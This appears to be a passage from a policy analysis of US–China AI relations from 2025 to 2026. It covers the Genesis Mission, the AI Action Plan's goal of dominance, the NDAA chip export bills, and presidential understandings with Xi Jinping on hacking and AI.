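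The Genesis Mission, which Donald Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, is the closest the government has come to the commission's proposal. The order describes a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Energy Department, which descends from the original project and runs its laboratories, to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data in one platform. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. Companies are partners in the effort.

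The resemblance is mostly in the language. The order does not set AGI as a goal, and the fields it lists include fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the work depends on what Congress provides. The mission is closer in substance to an idea in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which opposes a Manhattan Project for AGI and suggests an "Apollo project" for controllable AI, including a national program to speed up science with the Energy Department as a partner.

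### From racing to restricting

The commission then turned to other proposals. Its 2025 report called for a single federal agency to run sanctions and export controls. It also framed quantum computing as a race, urging Congress to adopt a goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI project, were chair and vice chair by the time USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) was published on November 18. Yet the AI proposals summarized in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) include no such project.

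Those proposals would restrict China's part in the American AI market. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would need independent security assessments and time-limited authorization for uses such as critical infrastructure. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to show that their sales did not use manufacturing capacity the United States needed, a requirement similar to the chip bills then before Congress. The commission also wanted a national data initiative. Kuiken had called a national data strategy its most important recommendation that August, according to the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026).

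One reason for the change may be that the commission thought export controls were preserving a large US lead, which would make a crash program less necessary. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, reports that the commission found China remained well behind in computing power, largely because of the controls.

The 2024 recommendation reflected existing opinion more than it changed policy. A bipartisan body had endorsed an idea already popular among some AI developers and China hawks, and a year later the president was using the same comparison, though he may not have taken it from the commission. *The Manhattan Trap* judged in January 2025 that the recommendation had so far had little influence on military or industrial policy. Its effect in Beijing may have been greater. When Kuiken led a delegation there in July 2026, the commission's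 first visit in seven years, he complained that it could not get many of the meetings it had sought. 观察者网 quoted Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, as saying that China regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral investigator.

### Defending an agreement after declaring a race

Senators who oppose an AI agreement could cite the commission's unanimous report much as Jon Kyl cited six former defense secretaries against the test ban. The United States has more computing power than China, so they could also argue that the same limit on both countries would restrict the United States more. A senator who thinks the country is in a race would see that as giving up its lead.

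Kuiken's reasoning about surprise would be an even greater obstacle to an agreement. A president defending an agreement would have to show that inspectors and intelligence agencies could catch China cheating. A senator who assumes that China is always further ahead than the agencies know would treat a clean inspection report as a sign that the inspectors had missed something. Multiyear contracts would have been another obstacle, because companies and their workers would have lobbied to protect them. Congress never authorized the contracts, but private investment in data centers has created similar interests.

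An arms race can also help a president get an agreement. In 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping a new missile defense system. Nixon kept the program, used it as a bargaining chip with Moscow, and gave up most of it in the ABM Treaty three years later. A president who had funded a large AI program could likewise offer to limit it, and would be harder to accuse of weakness. But Nixon could trade away interceptor sites because he did not need all of them. The commission described AGI as something to acquire before China does, and a president who had accepted that goal would struggle to explain to the Senate why the country should stop before reaching it.

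## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the goal of dominance

Donald Trump made it official policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in an executive order he signed on January 23, 2025, three days into his second term and two months after the commission published its proposal. The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave three of his advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving that goal. It also directed agencies to review everything they had done under Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump had revoked, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that goal.

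The White House then released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, under the heading "Winning the Race". Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan recommends more than 90 actions, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The All-In podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum hosted the launch. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who said China was racing toward AGI, had helped found the forum.

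Three days later, the Chinese government published its own action plan on global AI governance and proposed a new international organization for AI cooperation. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the organization started in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The two governments are courting many of the same countries. The United States offers to sell them American technology, while China promises to share AI so that a few American companies do not control it.

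### What the plan means by dominance

The American plan opens with a statement from Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction compares the contest to the space race and says that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. By this measure, a country wins when the rest of the world builds on its chips, models and applications. The commission instead wanted the US to acquire one kind of system before China did. But the plan also requires that America "have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and a limit on frontier AI could conflict with that.

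The plan's foreign policy section, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), starts from the premise that the United States leads in data centers, chips and models, and recommends turning that lead into a lasting alliance. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose packages of hardware, models, software and standards, and other agencies would help them close deals with any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". The section warns that countries unable to buy American AI would turn to rivals. Trump signed an order on these exports the day the plan was released, according to the government website *AI Action Plan*.

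The plan treats export controls as the other half of this policy. Officials would explore using features built into advanced chips to check that the chips were not in "countries of concern", and work with intelligence agencies to trace diverted ones. They would also write new controls on components of chipmaking machines, because existing rules covered the major systems but left out many of their parts. If allies sold China goods that American companies could not, the United States could impose tariffs on those allies or apply a rule that extends American export law to some goods made abroad.

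The AI Action Plan said that too many efforts at the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and elsewhere had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It called on the State and Commerce Departments to use American influence in these bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". These objections concern large multilateral bodies and would not apply directly to a bilateral agreement with China.

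### What the plan leaves open

The AI Action Plan's foreign policy recommendations neither propose nor forbid talks with Beijing, but some would help a president who wanted an agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with making biological and nuclear weapons. The plan reasons that because American models are ahead, the dangers found in them are likely to show what adversaries will soon have. A president could use the same reasoning to argue that both governments will face the same dangers and should share what they learn.

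The plan also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it calls for research on understanding and controlling models. It also calls for intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign frontier AI projects. The drafters wanted these tools for competing with China, but they would work as well for verifying an AI agreement, since inspectors would need reliable tests, a way to locate chips and good intelligence on the other side's work.

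The plan provides for testing, but it gives the center no power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Trump issued a separate order on model testing in June 2026.

### How a policy goal can constrain a president

Neither document legally prevents a president from making an agreement with China. The order's last section provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, and any president can revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. The plan has even less legal force because it consists of recommendations. Its influence depends on how officials, senators and companies use it.

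Officials treat the plan as instructions. When it launched, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (The White House, 2025) quoted Rubio as saying that its goals "set expectations for the Federal Government". The people who would draft an AI agreement and explain it to senators therefore work under a written policy of dominance. A Commerce official with orders to tighten chip controls could reasonably object to a draft that would loosen them. The president can overrule the objection, but senators may hear of it, as they heard of Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's objection in 1972.

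Senators who oppose an agreement could judge it by the standard of dominance, which is harder to meet than the equality Henry Jackson demanded in 1972. An AI agreement that held both countries to the same ceiling would meet Jackson's standard but not that of "unchallenged" dominance, because China could then have models as powerful as America's. Any real limit on American companies would look like a concession, however much China gave in return, and opponents could quote the president's own policy to say so.

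The plan gives companies an argument against domestic rules. According to the plan, the private sector must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if the country is to keep its lead, and agencies should consider withholding some AI funding from states whose rules would make that funding less effective. The free-market think tank R Street praised the approach in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. A day after the launch, the administration compiled praise from the industry in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), in which Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Trump "America's unique advantage". Lawmakers who accept that domestic rules help China win have a reason to reject the legislation needed to implement an AI treaty, even after the Senate has consented to the treaty.

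### Trump's refusals and Bessent's talks

The administration discussed AI with China in 2026 despite its goal of dominance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on economic relations with Beijing and helps lead on AI, ran the talks while also warning about the race. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, ranking it above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On September 8 he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) adds that Trump had aimed similar warnings at people who wanted to restrict data centers or slow AI down.

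A week later Bessent told Curi and Caputo that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). On September 20 he met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

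Two days after that meeting, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would "encourage it, not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). He said the Justice Department would keep watch instead. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he likened people who fear AI to those who had warned about global warming. He had already dismissed the threat to human existence as a "hoax" after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on September 12 asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

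On September 24, before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also." Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that he expected no steps toward guardrails. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI must always remain "under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interprets this contrast as a sign that Xi was somewhat open to setting boundaries.

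Trump was partly right about China. Its foreign ministry had also objected to calls from American companies to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". When the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures that month, neither the United States nor China joined them. Xi's phrase committed him to very little. Still, the summit ended with an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

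Bessent defended this combination of rivalry and talks in New York on November 10, a week before another meeting between the presidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them subject to human judgment. He said Americans "should harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, but that the talks could guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings.

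An alert channel and an exchange of testing methods would not limit what an American company may build. So far, then, the administration has treated dominance as a reason to refuse limits but not talks. Its refusal of limits is weak evidence that the policy constrains a president, because Trump agrees with the policy and would probably have rejected limits anyway. A better test would be a president who wanted limits and had to argue against a goal that he or a predecessor had set.

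The industry's argument against rules has since weakened somewhat. Elon Musk and Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported Amodei's call to slow down, though Huang called the fears overblown. On September 23, Amodei and Altman both asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Amodei suggested starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's promises. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no company can risk slowing down. But as Roytburg points out, a few well-funded companies could meet extensive testing requirements most easily, so competitors can dismiss the request for rules as self-interested.

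### Can a country seek both dominance and an agreement?

People who think the two goals are incompatible can argue that a limit preserving American dominance would leave China permanently behind. China's leaders have little reason to accept that while export controls also keep them from buying the best chips. Xi came to Washington in September wanting looser controls, but the action plan calls for tighter ones. The goal of dominance also gives the United States no good time to stop. While it is ahead, a limit seems to waste its lead, and if China catches up, a limit seems to come just when the United States most needs to move faster. According to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), the two countries "each see the other as the problem".

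Bessent takes the opposite view, that the American lead makes an agreement possible. He said in June that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". On this view, China negotiates because it worries about what American companies will build next, and a country that slowed down first would have less to offer in exchange for Chinese limits. A president who has spent years demanding dominance would also be harder to accuse of weakness at home for making a deal. Rivals have made such bargains before. According to *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026), a Korean report on the session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that competing powers in the Cold War had recognized the need to manage a shared threat to their existence.

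Bessent offered no evidence for his account of China's motives, and there are other possible explanations. Talks let Beijing present itself as the responsible power and give it a chance to ask for chips. The Cold War record does not clearly support him either. The United States had its greatest nuclear advantage in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. That year it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, but it would have kept its weapons until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. The two countries reached their missile agreements in 1972, when neither dominated.

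A lead is useful in bargaining only if the leading country will trade away some of it. Nixon had missile defense to trade. The closest equivalent today is access to advanced chips, which the American side has kept out of the AI talks. The case for excluding chips is serious, because China could keep them after breaking its promises, and the computing power would help its military as well as its companies. But if the United States will neither trade chip access nor accept limits on American models, it is hard to see what it could offer China in return for binding limits on Chinese AI.

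A president could try to satisfy both goals by proposing a freeze at current levels of computing power instead of an equal ceiling. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so senators who want dominance might accept it. But after the 1972 missile freeze left the United States with fewer missiles than the Soviet Union, Congress asked for equality in the next treaty. An AI freeze would leave China with less computing power, and its leaders would probably demand equality, as Senator Jackson did.

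## The 2026 chip export bills

A president may soon need a new law to offer China advanced chips in return for limits on its AI. In December 2026, congressional leaders added three bills about chips and chipmaking machines to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense bill. Members of both parties wrote and support the three bills, which makes them good evidence of how far the parties agree about China.

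The NDAA suits measures that a president might resist. Congress has passed one every year since 1961 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). As with the Wolf Amendment, a president could not veto the chip rules without vetoing the whole bill. The House Armed Services Committee released the final 4,110-page text for fiscal 2027 on December 8. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also contains a forest management act and a water projects act. On December 9 the text still awaited a vote, and the Senate wanted to combine it with a measure to keep the government open.

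### What the bills would do

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of Nvidia's H200, which the Commerce Department allows into China case by case. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* on December 4 that the bill also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely, in data centers abroad. A rule on shipments does not stop this because the chips never enter China.

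For other advanced chips, the act would adopt the procedure that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, explained that the Commerce Department would send proposed licenses to Congress, which could block one within 30 days by enacting a joint resolution. If the president vetoed the resolution, 34 senators could save the license by voting to sustain the veto, as with a nuclear cooperation agreement. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

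The bill began as a response to Trump's policy as much as to China's conduct. In January 2026, his administration made it easier to get export licenses for Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip. The January 21 version of the bill put those chips under congressional oversight, according to Lawfare. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* described an early House version that would also have ended existing licenses and blocked new ones until the administration submitted a national security strategy.

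The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling. According to Roll Call, the September version required tracking mechanisms on advanced chips and made exporters report any diversion or tampering. By December 4, Faisal was describing a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring, which would be easier for companies to meet.

The third bill, the MATCH Act, covers the machines that make chips. American officials would ask allied countries to match US controls on them within 150 days. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own license rules to that country's companies. The main targets are ASML of the Netherlands, whose machines print circuit patterns on silicon, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Negotiators softened the maintenance rules, so these companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from servicing them.

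The final text includes all three measures, according to *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026), published on December 9 by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. The article lists the 18-month ban on Blackwell chips, the congressional review, chip tracking, the MATCH Act and a requirement that the Commerce Department license remote access. It doesn't mention a presidential waiver, but a short news item on such a long bill could easily have left one out.

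### Who supports them

Each bill has bipartisan support. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the MATCH Act with Republican Jim Risch of Idaho and Democrats Andy Kim of New Jersey and Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate minority leader. Tom Cotton, who organized the 2015 letter to Iran, is the lead sponsor of the Senate's Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version 42 to 0 in March 2026.

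Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs that committee, introduced the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. FastDemocracy's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) lists Republicans Michael McCaul and Mike Lawler and Democrats Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove among the bill's cosponsors. The Senate version followed on April 30, 2026, and LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) classes it as bipartisan too. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, is its main advocate in the Senate. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, supports all three bills.

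Supporters stress the military value of advanced chips. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, called them "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Nvidia has said the Chinese military has not bought its chips, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people were smuggling computers containing them into China.

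### What the industry won and lost

A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, passed the Senate in 2025. It would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China. According to Lawfare, congressional negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

The companies tried again on September 3, 2026, when an industry coalition asked congressional leaders to keep Cotton's bill out of the NDAA and criticized the MATCH Act. The Information Technology Industry Council led the coalition, and its members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. In its letter, the coalition argued that tracking would spread the belief that American products "cannot be trusted". Anthropic did not join the industry campaign. By the end of the month, Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions, according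 to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

Some conservatives agreed with the companies. In November, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for leaving out rules that could harm the American chip industry. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Say no to veto* warned that a congressional veto over chip sales would cost companies money they need for research and push China to build up its own suppliers. Chinese regulators were already discouraging purchases of foreign chips.

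Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the decisive approval on December 3. It was the first time he had signaled support for the bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott then opened the hearing with Huang. Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill, and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?"

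Congress appears to have overcome a powerful industry, but Nvidia had less to lose than it did in 2025. It had told investors not to expect revenue from China and had stopped selling the licensed H200, though sales of less advanced chips in China still brought in $2.4 billion in its most recent quarter. ASML expected about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the Dutch government had objected on its behalf. The MATCH Act's one reported concession, on servicing machines, mattered most to ASML. Senators may be less willing to confront companies over a limit on frontier AI, because it would affect the companies' main business at home.

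The White House's position was less clear than in 2025. On September 23 its spokesman, Kush Desai, replied to Democratic criticism by claiming that Trump had "implemented the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". He also accused Democrats of doing nothing while the Biden administration let critical technology leave the country. In the statement Roll Call quoted, he neither endorsed the three bills nor threatened a veto.

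### What a president could no longer trade

Most existing controls on AI chips are regulations that the Commerce Department wrote under broad powers from Congress, so a president can have them loosened without a vote, as Trump did for the H200. If the bar on Blackwell chips becomes law without a waiver, the department could not lawfully license their sale to China, even if Trump had promised it to Xi Jinping.

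The president could not override the statute without a new law or a self-executing treaty, and the same would be true of Senator Hawley's proposed ban on AI ties with China. A ban enacted in December 2026 would last until about June 2028, seven months before Trump's term ends. Congress could then extend it, as it has repeatedly renewed the Wolf Amendment.

The bills would limit in advance what American negotiators could offer China in an AI agreement. Negotiators could still offer lower tariffs, H200 licenses that passed the 30-day review, or a promise not to add further controls, but they could not offer the newest chips on their own authority. Chipmaking machines would also be difficult to offer, because a president who wanted to relax those controls might have to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to reverse rules they had adopted under American pressure.

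If Congress passed a law approving the deal as a congressional-executive agreement, the same law could lift the chip ban, perhaps in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping its promises. The president would have to settle the terms with congressional leaders as well as with Beijing, but Chinese officials could be more confident that the chips would arrive.

Tracking could help or hinder an agreement. A system that locates advanced chips could be used to verify compliance, but China may not accept one that the United States designed to catch Chinese smugglers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in Nvidia's chips and cited American tracking proposals. If the two governments wanted to monitor chips, they would probably have to design the system together.

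Even a law limits a president only if he enforces it. In April 2024 Joe Biden signed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept renewing the order for about a year while he pursued a deal that needed Beijing's approval. Apple and Google restored the app to their stores after the attorney general assured them they would not face penalties.

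Trump could try the same with chips, but Nvidia would be taking a large risk. A later administration might prosecute the illegal sales, and senators are already investigating the company's exports. Chinese negotiators would have another reason to be cautious, because access that depends on a president ignoring a statute could end when he leaves office or changes his mind.

### Controls as leverage

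Supporters of strict controls reject the idea that the bills make an agreement harder. They can argue that China has more reason to bargain when it cannot get the chips any other way. If Trump gives the chips away in a trade deal, no later president can offer them in exchange for limits on AI. A ban in law also lets American negotiators tell Beijing truthfully that only a strong, verifiable promise would persuade Congress to lift it.

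The ban gives the United States bargaining power only if China wants what it withholds. Evidence of Chinese demand for the H200 is weak. Nvidia reported little interest after the government granted licenses in May 2026, and H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter. Smuggling and remote access point to stronger demand for newer chips. Beijing's reaction also suggests that the controls hurt China. In July, after lawmakers moved to put the bills into the NDAA, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The American bargaining position is therefore probably strongest in the newest chips and chipmaking machines, which the bills would make hardest for a president to trade.

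The advantage may also shrink with time. If controls push Chinese companies to develop good chips of their own, access to American chips will be worth less each year. A president would then do better to bargain early, while the 18-month ban is still in force and he cannot offer Blackwell chips without Congress.

Congress has tried to use a trade restriction as leverage before. In 1974 Senator Henry Jackson helped pass the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet government rejected a trade agreement with the United States in January 1975 and let fewer Jews leave that year. But the amendment let presidents waive the restriction for a year at a time, and they did so for China from 1980 until it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. A government may reject a public condition to avoid being seen giving in, but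 a president can offer a waiver in private. A waiver in the chip law, especially one that applied only if China accepted verified limits, would preserve more leverage than a flat ban.

### What "bipartisan" covers

Bipartisan agreement on chips combines hostility to China with distrust of Trump's dealings with Xi. The bills are poor evidence of opposition to talks on AI safety, though people often take this agreement as a sign of it.

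Hostility to China crosses party lines and does not depend on who is president. In March 2024, under Biden, the House passed the TikTok bill by 352 votes to 65, with 197 Republicans and 155 Democrats in favor. The Senate then passed a foreign aid package that included a revised version by 79 to 18. Democrats were supporting a Democratic president's policy, so distrust of Trump cannot explain their votes. Of the 65 opponents in the House, 50 were Democrats. Many opponents objected on free speech grounds.

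The votes on chips are weaker evidence of support for export controls than they seem. The bill that won 42 to 0 in committee would track chips without banning their sale, so members could support it with little political risk. A final vote on the NDAA will not measure support for the chip rules either, because members will be voting on the whole package. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its version in July by only 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of Trump's war in Iran. Commercial interests can also be mistaken for hostility to China. The final text would extend a ban on selling Chinese vehicles in the United States until at least 2042, and General Motors and Toyota lobbied for it.

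Distrust of Trump's dealings with Xi was most visible among Democrats. On September 23, as Xi visited Washington, Schumer called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". Warren wanted Congress to set AI export policy by law rather than leave it to talks between the administration and China. Both spoke six weeks before the midterm elections and had reason to make Trump look weak.

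Some Republicans shared the concern. In early December senators voted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he skipped a hearing on Nvidia chips in China, and the vote would have been difficult to pass without Republicans. According to a Political Wire headline, Cotton was pursuing an investigation of Nvidia "Even if It Implicates Trump". A new president might not face this suspicion, but a Democrat who offered China chips would probably face it from many more Republicans.

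Schumer and Warren's remarks in Roll Call were about chips and who negotiates, and neither senator objected to discussing AI risks with China. Other Democrats want an AI agreement, and 17 senators signed a letter on the subject in 2026. A senator can consistently support both denying China chips and an agreement limiting what both countries build, because both are ways to reduce the same danger. Anthropic stayed out of the campaign against the chip bills, and its chief executive asked the United Nations for shared rules on AI in the same month.

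The divisions could be reversed on an AI agreement. A Republican who opposes the chip bills because they burden American companies would have the same reason to oppose limits on frontier models. Warren and Schumer would be easier to win over if the agreement left chip controls unchanged, but China would then get less in return for its own limits.

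## What presidents have agreed with Xi Jinping without Congress

Congress can decide what American companies may sell to China, but presidents have not needed a vote to make promises to Xi Jinping. Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Donald Trump each reached understandings with him on hacking or AI. These were all political commitments, which are not legally binding.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

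Obama and Xi reached the first of these understandings during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property for the benefit of its own companies. They also set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline on cybercrime. The White House published the outcomes of the visit in a fact sheet, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), and China issued its own list.

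The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, such as the theft of more than 21 million people's records from the federal personnel office. American officials had discovered that theft earlier that year and linked the hackers to China.

Obama had some leverage. In 2014 federal prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before the visit officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions.

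The evidence on whether China kept its 2015 pledge is mixed. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye also pointed to other causes, including Xi's reorganization of the armed forces. In October 2017 Trump's officials and their Chinese counterparts agreed to keep carrying out the pledge. About a year later, a senior National Security Agency official said publicly that China was violating it. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign against companies. The Justice Department called the campaign a breach of the pledge, and China denied the charges.

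The pledge may have helped limit commercial hacking for a year or two, while the threat of sanctions was recent. It contained no penalty, so when the hacking increased again, the United States relied on criminal charges and tariffs, which it could have used without the pledge.

### One meeting on AI and one sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi first agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. In separate summaries of the meeting, the United States said the talks were meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI, while China listed a government dialogue on AI among the areas of cooperation.

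American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", as Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Talks open window for cooperation*, but the Americans objected to China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the meeting produced no joint statement, joint project or new rules. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

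In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi went further than their officials had and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their published accounts, and it was the first time China had made such a statement jointly with the United States.

Biden's promise required no change in American policy, which was already stricter. His administration's 2022 nuclear policy review committed the United States to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use them. A leader could still rely on AI to judge whether an attack was under way, and neither country can inspect the other's command system. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command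 and communications unrealistic and suggests that the two sides look for red lines both could accept.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump did not resume the Geneva talks when he returned to office. The subject came up again in spring 2026, after new American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

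Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on "best practices" for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, Semafor reported. Bessent was describing talks, although a protocol can also be a binding legal text. His aim was limited to criminals and terrorists and did not cover anything the two governments might build themselves.

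China described something broader. On May 19, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told a reporter that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he said the two countries needed to promote AI development and improve AI governance. He did not mention nonstate actors.

The two governments also described the summit as a whole differently. They had agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability", which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented along with benefits for American workers, farmers and industry. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two accounts and concluded that Washington was advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine. She called the result "a mutually useful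 ambiguity". Such ambiguity helps both leaders announce success, but the officials who carry out the agreement must first work out what was promised.

The AI talks had still not started in late July, when Asia Times (2026), citing Reuters, reported that they were planned for September. It also reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted to talk only because it feared losing the race. Bessent claimed roughly the opposite, that China was talking because it was behind.

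### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Chinese officials discussed AI in Manhattan the weekend before Xi's state visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24. According to the Chinese account carried by Sputnik's Chinese service (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and called for more cooperation.

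The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on a Friday. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released its version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on Saturday. The governments did not issue a joint text. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording, which differs from the Chinese wording in several places.

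| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

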